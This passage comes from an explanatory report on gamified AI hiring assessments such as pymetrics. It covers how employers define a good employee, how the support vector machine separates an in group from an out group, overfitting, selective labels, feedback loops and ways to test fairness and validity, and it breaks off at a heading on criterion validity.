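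Even a criterion as innocent-looking as punctuality can put some groups at a disadvantage. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) supposes that poorer employees can rarely afford to live in the city centre, so traffic and unreliable transport make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late will disadvantage them, even if they do better work in every other respect. A hospital still has good reason to care about punctuality because it can't leave a ward unstaffed, but a software company has a much weaker case.

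### Choosing a target variable

Researchers call turning an aim into something a model can predict *problem formulation*. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an influential law review article, helped establish it as a source of unintended discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains the article's point with spam. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, so someone who labels emails records a distinction that already exists. There is no such agreement on who is a good employee, so the employer creates that category by defining it.

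Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how the choice of target can lead to unequal results. The target, such as punctuality, may be unevenly distributed between groups. It may be measured less accurately for one group, for example when supervisors underrate its members. Or the available features may predict it less well for one group, so the model makes more mistakes about that group. An employer that looks only at the finished model could miss all three problems. If the labels used to test the model contain the same errors as the labels used to train it, the model will appear accurate when it reproduces those errors.

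In the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applicants, using its own past admissions decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the British Medical Journal's verdict that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system.

Fairness tests that compare a model's predictions with labels have the same weakness, because faults in the labels distort the results. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness and judged that 69% of them used a questionable stand-in for the outcome of interest as the label. Tests that compare only the share of each group that passes, as the four-fifths rule does, proved the most robust because they depend least on the labels. For the same reason, a model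 can pass the four-fifths test with a poor definition of a good employee.

Employers rarely settle on a definition in one go. Passi and Barocas studied a similar problem at a large US company, where one of them worked on the data science team for six months in 2017. One of the company's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were looking for a car loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, but his colleagues disagreed about what that meant. Some looked at a person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance.

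Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. According to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Many people were in the range 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the cutoff, and the model classified them little better than chance. The company halted the project two months later. By then, one of its analysts was attributing the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, an explanation that left out the original question of what makes a lead good.

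Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, and the insurer's definition of a good agent is another. The insurer starts with agents who sell a lot, narrows that to those who sold more than the median last year, and then to those whose managers got them to play the games. Each step is reasonable, but two agents whose sales differ by a single policy can fall on opposite sides of the median, and nobody at the insurer decided that reaction time in the dot game should matter.

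### The case for letting employers choose

Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that reasonable people will disagree about what makes an employee "good", but they didn't conclude that employers should stop defining it. Two insurers can legitimately want different agents. One that wants to grow fast may care most about new policies, while one that has just been fined for mis-selling may care most that customers understand what they bought. An outsider who imposed one definition on both would be making a business decision for them, and wouldn't obviously be more neutral.

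Interviewers also rely on their idea of a good employee, usually without writing it down. One may prefer confident people and another people who remind him of himself, and a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out which. A formal definition is easier to challenge than an unstated preference. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) argues that having to turn a goal into a formal problem can "make explicit the beliefs, values, and goals" behind a project and gives people a chance to debate them. If the insurer writes down "sold more than the median last year", its staff can object that this punishes agents in poor districts.

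The pymetrics process offered only part of this advantage. A list of 75 names that managers drew up from memory can be as opaque as an interviewer's hunch. An employer that used sales figures at least had a rule that someone could question.

Models may improve on the people who supplied their labels. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* sets out a theoretical model in which random inconsistency in human decisions helps a computer learn. Inconsistent managers sometimes choose people they would usually turn down, and the computer can then learn from how those people perform. With enough inconsistency, it can overcome some of the managers' bias, both in whom they choose and in how they grade the results. The conditions for removing bias completely are extreme, and the paper describes a reduction as more plausible. The low agreement between supervisors might therefore help a little,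 but not with people the employer never hired or with a prejudice that all the supervisors share.

Even if employers may choose how to define a good employee, it remains an open question how far they should consider the effects of that choice on different groups. Barocas and Selbst argue that designers must consider predicted effects from the start if they are to avoid them. An employer might find, for instance, that it can identify good agents as well by customer renewals as by new sales, and that using renewals puts fewer women at a disadvantage. Critics could reply that choosing a definition because of its effect on women also takes sex into account. In their 2016 article, Barocas and Selbst trace such conflicts to two theories of discrimination law. Under *anticlassification*, it is wrong to treat people differently because of their race or sex. Under *antisubordination*, the goal is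 to end the lower standing of some groups, and taking group membership into account to do so is more acceptable.

An employer can test its definition without settling that argument. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests checking whether a proposed target variable predicts other outcomes it should be related to. The insurer could look at whether agents who beat the median last year also keep their customers, receive few complaints and sell well again this year, perhaps in a different territory. If they don't, the label "good employee" mostly reflects a good year or a good district. The check takes some data and a few hours' work, and the insurer could do it before asking anyone to play a game.

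Ready-made job profiles, which Harver now advertises, take much of this choice away from the employer. Raghavan and colleagues note that assessments built from several clients' data can draw on a wider range of people and depend less on one company's habits. They may also suit a particular job less well. An employer that buys one relies on someone else's idea of a good employee, and may know no more about that idea than its applicants do.

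## How a model learns to find applicants who resemble them

Once an employer had settled its list of good employees, a pymetrics data scientist collected gameplay data from those employees, the in group, and from an out group that stood in for the likely applicants. The data scientist drew the out group from pymetrics' database of more than 2 million past players. Wilson and colleagues found that the model was trained only on these two sets of data, so sales figures and managers' ratings affected it only through the choice of who was on the list.

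### Preparing the data

After correcting for phone play and removing players who had missed too many games, the data scientist limited extreme values. Each feature had an acceptable range, typically several standard deviations either side of the average, and the software moved any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Suppose reaction times in the dot game average 450 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 80 and an upper limit of 850. If an agent answered the door during the game and averaged 2,000 milliseconds, the software would change that average to 850.

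The software then replaced each remaining missing value with the feature's median. An agent with no recorded reaction time might be assigned the median of 440 milliseconds, which makes her look typical on that feature whether or not she is. One skipped game can leave several values missing, because each game produces several features. Wilson and colleagues also trained models on data filled in by other methods, but those models predicted no better.

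Finally, the software put all 64 features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With an average of 450 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 80, a reaction time of 410 milliseconds becomes (410 − 450) / 80 = −0.5, or half a standard deviation faster than average. Without this step, a feature measured in hundreds of milliseconds would count for far more than one measured as a share between 0 and 1.

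### Separating the in group from the out group

To tell the groups apart, pymetrics used its own version of a *support vector machine*, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two sets of examples. Wilson and colleagues thought this a reasonable choice for a small number of features and few labelled people. The company's code is secret, but the auditors call its models interpretable, which fits the simplest, linear version of the method. In its textbook form, that version gives each player a number:

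f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + b

Here x₁ to x₆₄ are the player's scaled features, w₁ to w₆₄ are their weights in the model, and b is a constant. The player falls on the in group's side of the boundary if the total is positive and on the out group's side if it is negative. If reaction time has a weight of 0.6, the quick reaction of the player who took 410 milliseconds lowers that player's total by 0.3.

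Training finds the weights and the constant that make the following sum as small as possible:

½(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₆₄²) + C × Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The label yᵢ is +1 if player i belongs to the in group and −1 if she belongs to the out group. The part after C is a penalty for errors, summed over all players. An in-group player whose total is 1.4 adds nothing to the penalty. One whose total is 0.3 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and adds 0.7. One whose total is −0.5 is on the wrong side and adds 1.5.

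The part before C penalizes large weights. Smaller weights widen the band around the boundary in which players count as too close. The constant C sets how much errors matter compared with the size of the weights. A higher C makes the model fit the training players more closely, with fewer errors but a more complex rule.

Players far from the boundary on the correct side have no effect on where it ends up. The insurer could remove an agent whose play is obviously unlike the public's from the training data and get the same model. The boundary depends most on the agents who play much like the public.

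The two groups can also differ greatly in size. Fisher Phillips' *Thinking About Gamified AI Hiring Assessments?* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes an unnamed vendor that compares 50 successful employees with 10,000 random players. A model that put everyone in the out group would be right 99.5% of the time but useless. Developers usually deal with this by weighting errors on in-group members more heavily than errors on out-group members.

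Fisher Phillips writes that the vendor's model scores applicants on how closely their play matches the high performers', which is only roughly true if the boundary is linear. If the insurer's agents are slower than the public and slowness earns points, an applicant who is slower than every agent earns even more points. She scores well because she is far over on the agents' side of the boundary, even though she doesn't play like any of them.

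pymetrics did not simply keep the first model it trained. It also searched for combinations of features that predicted well with smaller differences between groups, as part of its fairness testing.

### From score to tier

For each applicant, the finished model produced a score between 0 and 1, which pymetrics used as a percentile. The company usually placed its cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles. In the population used to set the percentiles, half would be "Not Recommended", 20% "Recommended" and 30% "Highly Recommended". Clients could move the cut-offs and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, could also have the results divided into five tiers. A job's actual applicants may score differently from the comparison population, which may be why the models recommended 58.2% of them on average rather than 50%.

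A percentile is a rank, so it doesn't show how far apart two people's scores are. Applicants at the 49th and 51st percentiles may have played almost identically, but the first will most likely be rejected and the second may get an interview.

A score of 0.72 means that an applicant plays more like the in group than 72% of the comparison population does. It doesn't mean she has a 72% chance of being good at the job. The pymetrics patent, *Systems and Methods for Data-Driven Identification of Talent*, describes the fit score as predicting how likely someone is to suit a position, but the training data support only the narrower claim about similarity.

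### What the score compares

The people in the out group got the label −1 because they came from the database, not because anyone had judged how well they would do the job. Some of them might have made excellent insurance agents. The insurer's weak agents were in neither group. The model was therefore trained to tell chosen employees from the general pool, and it could do this partly by using traits that the insurer's good and weak agents share.

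An invented example shows how. Suppose two traits are spread like this, and that the out group resembles the applicants:

| Trait | Good agents | Weak agents | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays slowly and deliberately | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Recovers quickly after a loss | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Deliberate play is equally common among good and weak agents, so it doesn't help identify the good ones. But it is twice as common in the in group as among applicants, so playing deliberately doubles an applicant's odds of being classed as in group. If her odds were even before, her chance rises from 50% to 67%. Not playing deliberately cuts her odds to a third, which would lower her chance from 50% to 25%.

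Quick recovery distinguishes good agents from weak ones, but it raises an applicant's odds by only a fifth because it is almost as common among applicants as among good agents. A support vector machine doesn't calculate odds this way, but it would also give more weight to deliberate play than to quick recovery.

It is unknown how far real models do this. Wilson and colleagues checked pymetrics' fairness claims but did not audit the link between the games and job performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of whether the models chose good workers or how well the models reflected what employers wanted.

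Such a trait could arise in several ways. The insurer may have recruited from the same few universities for years, or its managers may like calm people. The trait could also come from the circumstances of play. Incumbents play because their employer has asked them to, while many people in the database were applying for a job and may have played more cautiously, so a model could reward applicants for playing like someone who already has a job.

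There is still a good argument for using the general pool. A hospital's surgeons nearly all have steady hands, so steadiness won't separate its best surgeons from its worst, but the hospital should still want it in applicants. The same could be true of deliberate play among insurance agents, if people without it tend to fail early and leave. The model has to sort applicants, and if it is trained only on staff, it can't learn the value of a trait they all share.

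The training data look the same whether the job requires the trait or the insurer merely tends to hire people who have it. The insurer could at least check whether the model has learned anything about performance by asking its weak agents to play the games and scoring them with the finished model. If they pass as often as the good agents do, the model has learned to recognise the insurer's agents in general rather than its good ones.

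### Comparing top performers with the rest

The pymetrics patent also describes a model that compares employees with one another. In its Example 18, a consulting firm with 22 employees named four of them as top performers, and the software treated the other 18 as bottom performers. It used everyone's gameplay to give each employee a fit score from 0 to 100, with 60 as the dividing line. The model put all four top performers in the top group, along with two of the other employees. It therefore classified 20 of the 22 correctly, which the patent reports as 91% accuracy.

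That figure is less impressive than it looks, because calling everyone a bottom performer would have been right for 18 of the 22 people, or 82%. That rule would have missed all four top performers, while the model identified all of them. But two of the six people the model placed in the top group didn't belong there.

The larger problem is that the 91% comes from the same 22 people the software used to build the model. Example 18 gives no result for employees whose gameplay the software had not used. Later examples in the patent apply models to job applicants and to other companies' staff, and raise the separate question of whether the scores predict anything an employer cares about.

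Comparing employees with one another removes the fault in the invented example, because a trait shared by good and weak agents can't tell them apart. But it makes the shortage of data worse. The out group can contain thousands of people, whereas a firm with 22 employees can supply at most 22. Many of its weakest employees may already have left, and a manager may not want to name the rest in writing.

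### Too many features for too few people

A model *overfits* when it learns chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for other people. The risk is higher when the data has more features and fewer people.

Suppose none of the 64 features is related to selling insurance, and the insurer's 75 good agents are in effect a random sample of the public. Their averages will still differ a little from the public's by luck. On about three features, the gap will be larger than 0.23 standard deviations, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A model that gave weight to those features would look better than chance on the 75 agents but do no better than chance on applicants.

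Combining features makes it even easier to find patterns that aren't there. With 64 features, a linear boundary can perfectly separate any 65 people into two groups, whatever their labels, unless their results line up in some special way. With 130 people labelled by coin toss, it can still separate the two groups perfectly half the time. An insurer that compared 65 good agents with 65 weak ones could therefore get a perfect result from labels that meant nothing.

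Twenty-one features would have been enough to separate any four of the 22 employees in Example 18 from the rest. The model made two mistakes, so it either used fewer features or was constrained in some way, such as by a penalty for large weights.

Vendors know about this problem. According to the patent, its methods can beat traditional ones when there are many attributes and little training data, and support vector machines penalise large weights partly to address this problem. Another safeguard is *cross-validation*, in which the developer trains the model on some of the people, tests it on the others, and repeats this with a different split. pymetrics did this by training on 80% of the in group and checking whether the model recognised the remaining 20%.

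Cross-validation protects against overfitting, but if a developer tries many combinations of features and keeps the best, the result will be partly luck. Cross-validation also doesn't correct problems with the choice of comparison group. Deliberate play would be just as common among the agents held back for testing as among the others, so a model that relied on it would still pass the test.

### Applicants who never get the chance to prove the model wrong

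Suppose the insurer received 2,404 applications, hired 20 people whom the model had recommended, and found after a year that 15 of them were selling well. That 75% success rate doesn't show whether the model helped, because nobody knows how the roughly 1,005 applicants it did not recommend would have done. If 75% of the people the insurer would have hired from that group would also have sold well, the model did not help it choose better agents.

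Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) illustrate it with examples from bail, credit and health care in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A court learns whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if it grants bail, and a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes alone can misrepresent how well an algorithm performs.

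Methods for estimating the missing outcomes depend on assumptions. One method from Liu and colleagues assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from those with unknown outcomes. It also requires every kind of person to have some chance of being observed. A strict cut-off breaks that second condition. If the insurer never hires anyone below the 50th percentile, it has no low-scoring agents whose sales it could use to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed.

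The insurer discovers the model's mistakes only when someone the model recommended turns out to be a poor agent. It can correct for those mistakes, but if the model rejects someone who would have been the insurer's best agent, she goes to work elsewhere and the insurer's records don't show the error.

Vendors can fairly point out that human recruiters don't find out how the people they reject would have performed either. Recruiters also may not be very good at choosing. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how a Fortune 500 firm chose applicants for first interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Among the applicants the firm interviewed, those whom recruiters were more likely to pick for an interview were no more likely to be hired.

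### When the model's choices become its training data

People hired through the games become incumbents, and some of them may be part of the next model's in group. Wilson and colleagues report that when pymetrics's checks showed that a model in use no longer met the fairness standard, the company withdrew it and trained another on updated data. It is unknown how often a new in group included people whom an earlier model had let through.

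Suppose that applicants who play deliberately are twice as likely as others to pass the games. The insurer's old hiring methods turned an applicant pool in which 40% played deliberately into a staff in which 80% did. If it keeps those methods and adds the games, the share among new hires rises to about 89%. A second model trained on an in group like that would cut other applicants' odds to less than a fifth, whereas the first model cut them to a third. By then almost everyone at the insurer would play deliberately, so few employees without the trait would be left to show that it doesn't matter.

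The loop doesn't always narrow the workforce. If the games completely replaced the old methods and interviewers ignored deliberate play, only about 57% of new hires would have the trait, and the staff would become more varied. This supports vendors who present games as a replacement for sifting CVs, but if an employer adds the games and changes nothing else, its staff becomes less varied.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of learning from past choices, using CVs rather than games. They simulated whom the firm would have interviewed under each model. The first, an ordinary prediction model, picks the applicants with the best predicted outcomes and updates as results come in. The second also *explores*. When two applicants have the same predicted outcome, it picks the one whose prediction is less certain, because her result will provide more information.

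| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models would have chosen. "Hired" means that a person received an offer and accepted it, so the rates depend on the firm's judgement and not on how well people worked. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small group of hires. Those ratings suggested that choosing people who were likely to be hired did not lead to worse performance on the job.

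The main versions of both models used applicants' race and sex, which pymetrics kept out of its training data. A version of the exploring model without that information still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The study is the best available evidence that a model can predict better than people and still exclude groups it has little data on. It doesn't show how much of this result comes from retraining, or whether models trained on gameplay would give the same result.

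A model that has learned managers' preferences can also weaken the interview that follows. If the insurer's managers chose the in group and then interview the applicants, both steps may favour the same kind of person. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) mathematically model a screening algorithm followed by a manager's decision. In their model, if the accuracy of both stays constant, the average quality of hires falls as the manager's judgements and the algorithm's become more alike. In the extreme case, an interviewer who always agrees with the algorithm never catches its mistakes.

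### Ways to get the missing evidence

An employer can use both the general pool and its weak incumbents as comparison groups. It could train the model against the pool, as pymetrics did, and use it only if good agents also score higher than weak ones. This check needs fewer weak agents than training a model on them would. With 30 good and 30 weak agents held back from training, only a fairly large difference in scores would show up clearly, but without one the employer has little reason to think the model identifies good agents.

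Pymetrics already followed up on hires, according to the process described by Wilson and colleagues, who urged larger studies of the performance data the company collected from its clients. Fisher Phillips advises employers to revalidate their models periodically. An employer can compare agents who only just passed with agents who scored near the top. If the top scorers don't sell more, the score does little to predict sales above the cut-off. Follow-up can't show whether the cut-off is in the right place, because nobody below it was hired.

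To learn about rejected applicants, an employer has to hire some of them. The insurer could pick 50 of its 1,005 at random and send them on to the next stage without telling interviewers their scores. If it hired one in 20, it would gain two or three agents, far too few to judge a model by. A vendor with many clients could combine results from hundreds of positions, although the jobs and the definitions of a good employee would differ.

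Employers may object that they buy the games to avoid interviewing people who are unlikely to succeed. Random selection has a substantial downside only if the model works. The insurer could also run the trial before relying on the model. For a few months, every applicant would play the games, and the insurer would hire as usual without looking at the scores. A year later, it would compare the scores of the people it hired with their sales. This still wouldn't show how applicants rejected by the old methods would have performed, but it would judge low scorers and high scorers by the same measure.

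Exploring and random selection spread chances more widely without relying on managers' tastes. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a more targeted approach, which shortlists people who would probably be overlooked by managers but are competitive by the managers' own criteria. In simulations using data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms, this approach raised the share of women among hires with little loss of quality. It could help keep an in group from narrowing, but it still relies on the managers' view of what makes a good candidate.

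## How a different definition changes who is selected

If the insurer changes its definition of "good", it may pick different employees for its in-group, and the model may then recommend different applicants.

### Six agents and two weightings

Suppose the insurer has six sales agents and wants the best three for its in group. It has three measures of each agent: policies sold last year, an average rating out of 10 from colleagues, and years with the company. It divides the number of policies by 10 to put the measures on similar scales. The first weighting is 70% sales, 20% peer rating and 10% tenure, and the second is 30%, 40% and 30%. All the numbers are invented.

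| Agent | Sex | Policies | Peer rating | Years | Score, first weighting | Score, second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | F | 60 | 9 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Ben | M | 100 | 5 | 2 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Chloe | F | 70 | 8 | 9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| David | M | 90 | 7 | 6 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Emma | F | 50 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Frank | M | 80 | 7 | 3 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

Ben's score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.2 under the first weighting and 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6 under the second. With the first weighting, the insurer selects David, Ben and Chloe, so one of the three is a woman. With the second, it selects Chloe, Anna and David, so two of the three are women. Anna replaces Ben only because the insurer now gives sales less weight.

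The choice of scale also affects who is selected. Many analysts would measure each agent in standard deviations from the team's average instead of dividing policies by 10. With that change, the first weighting puts Frank narrowly ahead of Chloe, and the in group is all men. An insurer could easily treat the scale as a technical detail and leave it to whoever built the spreadsheet.

Real appraisals can diverge in the same way. Somers, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes research by Benson, Li and Shue on 30,000 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. On average, women got higher performance ratings than men but 8.3% lower potential ratings, and were 14% less likely to be promoted. An in group chosen by performance ratings would probably have included a larger share of women than one chosen by potential ratings.

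### FairTargetSim

Choosing a different in group affects applicants only if its members also play the games differently. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a free simulator that lets people try out definitions of a good employee on real test scores. It uses eleven short tests of five traits: four of memory, three of information-processing speed, two of reasoning, one of attention and one of behavioural restraint (a go/no-go game).

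The user sets five sliders to show how much each trait matters in a good employee, then chooses a second, different setting. For each setting, the software calculates everyone's weighted average and draws 100 "good employees" at random from the top 15%. Everyone else is labelled "not good", including the rest of the top 15%. In training, the 100 have evenly spaced weights, from 0.99 for the highest scorer to 0.01 for the lowest. The software then trains a support vector machine, the kind of model pymetrics used, on each set of labels. The user can compare the sex, age, education and nationality of the people each model selects, and look up how each model ranks a particular person.

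Gala and colleagues report that a new definition often changes the make-up of the selected group, and they call the differences "stark". They show this mainly in charts of example runs. Their only numerical comparison gives American candidates a median score of about 0.57 under one model and 0.63 under the other. These medians don't show how many more Americans the second model would select. A later version, Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2025), *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition*, repeats this comparison and still lists real hiring and studies of users as future work, so it is unknown whether employers who try the simulator go on to choose their definitions differently.

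Scores on the simulator's tests vary with age, education and sex, so it makes sense that the sliders change who gets selected. The tests come from Lumos Labs, the company behind the brain-training program Lumosity. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* (Morrison, Simone and colleagues, 2015) analysed eight of the company's tests, seven of which are in the simulator. Among more than 110,000 people, age, education and sex together accounted for 36% of the variation in overall scores. Performance peaked at about 25 and then declined. The decline was linear on most tests but followed a different curve on the two reasoning tests, so moving weight from speed to reasoning may well change the ages of the people selected. People with more education did better on every test, so they have an advantage wherever the sliders are set.

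The simulator probably exaggerates how much the definition of a good employee affects who is selected. Its users define "good" by weighting traits, whereas employers name particular employees as good. The simulator's labels therefore come from the same test scores that its model uses as inputs, which guarantees a link between being "good" and doing well on certain tests. In a real workplace, an agent's sales may have little to do with how she plays the games. If so, models trained on sales and on peer ratings could differ mostly by chance.

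Chance also affects the simulator's results. *A massive dataset of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based cognitive assessment* (Jaffe, Kaluszka and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,504 people took this set of tests. If the simulator uses them all, the top 15% is about 226 people, and two draws of 100 from that group would have only about 44 people in common, even with identical slider settings. A user can get a sense of how much the results depend on chance by entering the same settings twice.

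The 1,504 people were Lumosity users in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand who chose to take the tests, not job applicants, and the dataset doesn't record their race. A slider's name can also mislead. Jaffe and colleagues explain that the go/no-go score is a player's average reaction time on correct presses, so a user who asks for more "behavioural restraint" is largely asking for speed.

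### How much difference a definition makes

If all measures of performance agreed perfectly, every weighting would pick the same people. Viswesvaran and Ones point out that the different parts of job performance are positively correlated, which suggests that they share a general factor. This is a good reason to expect employers' definitions to overlap, but the overlap can be modest. If two measures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, about 60% of the people in the top half on one are also in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.66, the highest between any two of the Lumos Labs tests, the share is 73%.

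Psychologists studied how the definition of good performance affects hiring long before vendors sold machine-learning models. In *The effects of varying conceptualizations of job performance on adverse impact*, Hattrup, Rock and Scalia (1997) used correlations from earlier meta-analyses to simulate employers that gave different weights to task performance (doing the core work) and contextual performance (such as helping colleagues). They compared how the weights affected the share of minority applicants hired, adverse impact and the predicted performance of those hired. They also described approaches that, in the simulation, reduced adverse impact while raising predicted performance.

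The clearest figures come from health care. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, used partly synthetic data that closely mirrors patient records from a large academic hospital, which offered extra care to the patients with the highest risk scores. They trained one model to predict patients' total costs, another to predict avoidable costs and a third to predict the number of active chronic illnesses, then compared the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The models were within 5 percentage points on most outcomes, such as the share of all costs that these patients accounted for, but the share of Black patients differed by more than 10 points.

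They also tried every mix of the three targets, and the choice of mix changed the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target changed it for 1% to 2%. When the models selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected made the list under every mix. An employer could likewise find the applicants whose result doesn't depend on how it defines a good employee, and look more closely at the others.

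The hospital data included outcomes for every patient and detailed records from which to predict them. An insurer with 75 agents and 64 gameplay features has much less data, so the size of the effect could be different in hiring.

### How a model can pass a fairness test on biased labels

Suppose the insurer's supervisors rate 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are in fact good agents. The supervisors recognise all 50 good men but only 42 of the good women. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly recommends 50 men and 42 women. If the insurer then uses the same ratings to check whether the model misses good women more often than good men, it will find that the model misses nobody. The model has actually missed 8 of the 50 good women, or 16%, but the check can't detect this because the ratings don't count those women as good.

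The model recommends 50% of the men and 42% of the women, so comparing pass rates would at least show a gap. But with an impact ratio of 0.84, the model also passes the four-fifths rule.

Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that makes the same mistake with performance reviews. Their remedy, called *sensitivity analysis*, shows how far faulty labels could have distorted a fairness test, though it can't recover the true labels. The auditor assumes a limit on the share of labels that are wrong, then searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data within that limit. She repeats this with higher limits until the range is too wide to be useful. The search requires only each person's group, label and prediction, so an outsider could run it without seeing the games or the model's code.

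In the insurer's case, a 4% limit on wrong labels allows 8 among 200 people. If all eight are good women whom the supervisors overlooked, the model misses 16% of good women and no good men. If all eight are good men, it misses 8 of 58, or 14%, and no good women. The true gap could therefore be as large as 16 points against women or 14 points against men even when the measured gap is zero.

With some measures, the range widens very quickly. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on a standard dataset to have equal error rates across groups. When they allowed for 5% of labels being wrong and 5% of the population missing from the data, the worst-case gap reached the largest possible value. Real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging way, but 5% is a low error rate for a supervisor's opinion. In the earlier example of 150 agents, with a reliability of 0.52, two supervisors would disagree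 on 48 agents when judging who belonged in the top half. If each agent truly belongs in one half or the other, one supervisor is wrong in each disagreement, so the two are wrong about at least 16% of agents on average.

An auditor can narrow the range by making further assumptions. One is that supervisors sometimes overlook good agents but never rate a bad one as good. Another is that, among the good agents in each group, which ones supervisors overlook is unrelated to the model's predictions. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if both hold, the measured share of good agents the model misses is correct. The second assumption fails in the insurer's case, because the model has learned to miss the same women the supervisors overlook.

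### Choosing a definition with more care

An employer can start by asking several managers which employees they consider good, as Gala and colleagues advise, and try different ways of weighting the answers. It might average the managers' ratings, or take only the agents whom all of them name. With only about 51 names common to two supervisors' lists of 75, requiring agreement would leave barely enough people for a typical in group. The main drawback of asking several managers is the time it takes them, and in many workplaces only one manager knows an employee's work well. Averaging makes ratings more consistent but doesn't remove prejudices the managers share.

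The insurer could also ask the agents themselves what good work looks like. But according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), workers in the same job find it hard to agree on how to measure performance, and there is generally no "ultimate" standard to settle the matter.

Using several measures makes the definition less dependent on the faults of any one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. The insurer can add up sales, ratings and tenure, as in the example of the six agents, and train a single model on the agents with the highest totals. Or it can train a separate model for each measure and average the applicant's scores. The two methods give the same result for ordinary linear regression, but may not for a model trained on an in group. With separate models, the insurer can change the weights later without retraining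 anything, and can see which measure is responsible for a difference between groups. However, it needs good records on every measure, and each model still has only a small in group to learn from. The simulation by Hattrup and colleagues and the hospital data both suggest that the weights can matter, but neither shows which weights are right.

The employer can then compare the models that different definitions produce before it chooses one. Having all 150 agents play the games for 25 minutes each takes about 63 hours of staff time. After that, the insurer can try any number of definitions without asking anyone to play again. It could run each model on the same past players, such as the vendor's bias group, and see how selection rates differ and how many people's results change. It should also retrain each model on slightly different agents under the same definition, because with 75 people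 some of the differences will be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they don't know whether it could have produced alternatives for clients at a similar cost.

Selection rates alone don't show whether a definition is good. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes checking whether a model predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts people's sex or race. The insurer could use several acceptable outcomes, such as sales, renewals and ratings. The method first adjusts the model's scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the comparison. It then tests whether the errors are smaller for the acceptable outcomes than for sex or race.

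Coston tried this test on law-school data, using models that predicted first-year grades from applicants' test scores and college grades. The ordinary model's predictions correlated at 0.39 with race but at only 0.22 to 0.29 with three measures of success. That model passed the test for sex but failed for race, and a version trained to conceal race also failed for race. A failure is inconclusive because there may be too little data, and 93% of the people in this dataset were white. If a model keeps failing with more data, Coston advises revisiting the definition before adjusting the model. To run the test, the insurer would need the sex and race of its own agents, which pymetrics' training data left out.

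When many definitions are compared, one of them may pass by luck. Coston recommends listing the definitions beforehand and setting a stricter standard when there are more tests. Two definitions, each tested for sex and for race, make four tests, so the strongest result has to reach a significance level of 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

Finally, the employer can write down why it chose its definition. This takes an hour or two and may be uncomfortable. There is less evidence for it than for the other steps. The best argument comes from cases like CarCorp, where people lost track of the original question. A page from the client would have added little work to the checklist that pymetrics' data scientists already filled in. The insurer, for example, could explain why it counted peer ratings for 20% and not 40%, which agents it left out, what other definitions it tried, and who decided how to scale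 the sales figures.

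## Whether the scores predict job performance

However carefully the insurer defines a good agent, the games help only if the applicants selected on their scores sell more than the rejected applicants would have sold. Evidence of *criterion validity* is usually a correlation between test scores and the criterion, such as a year's sales.

### Testing staff or following applicants

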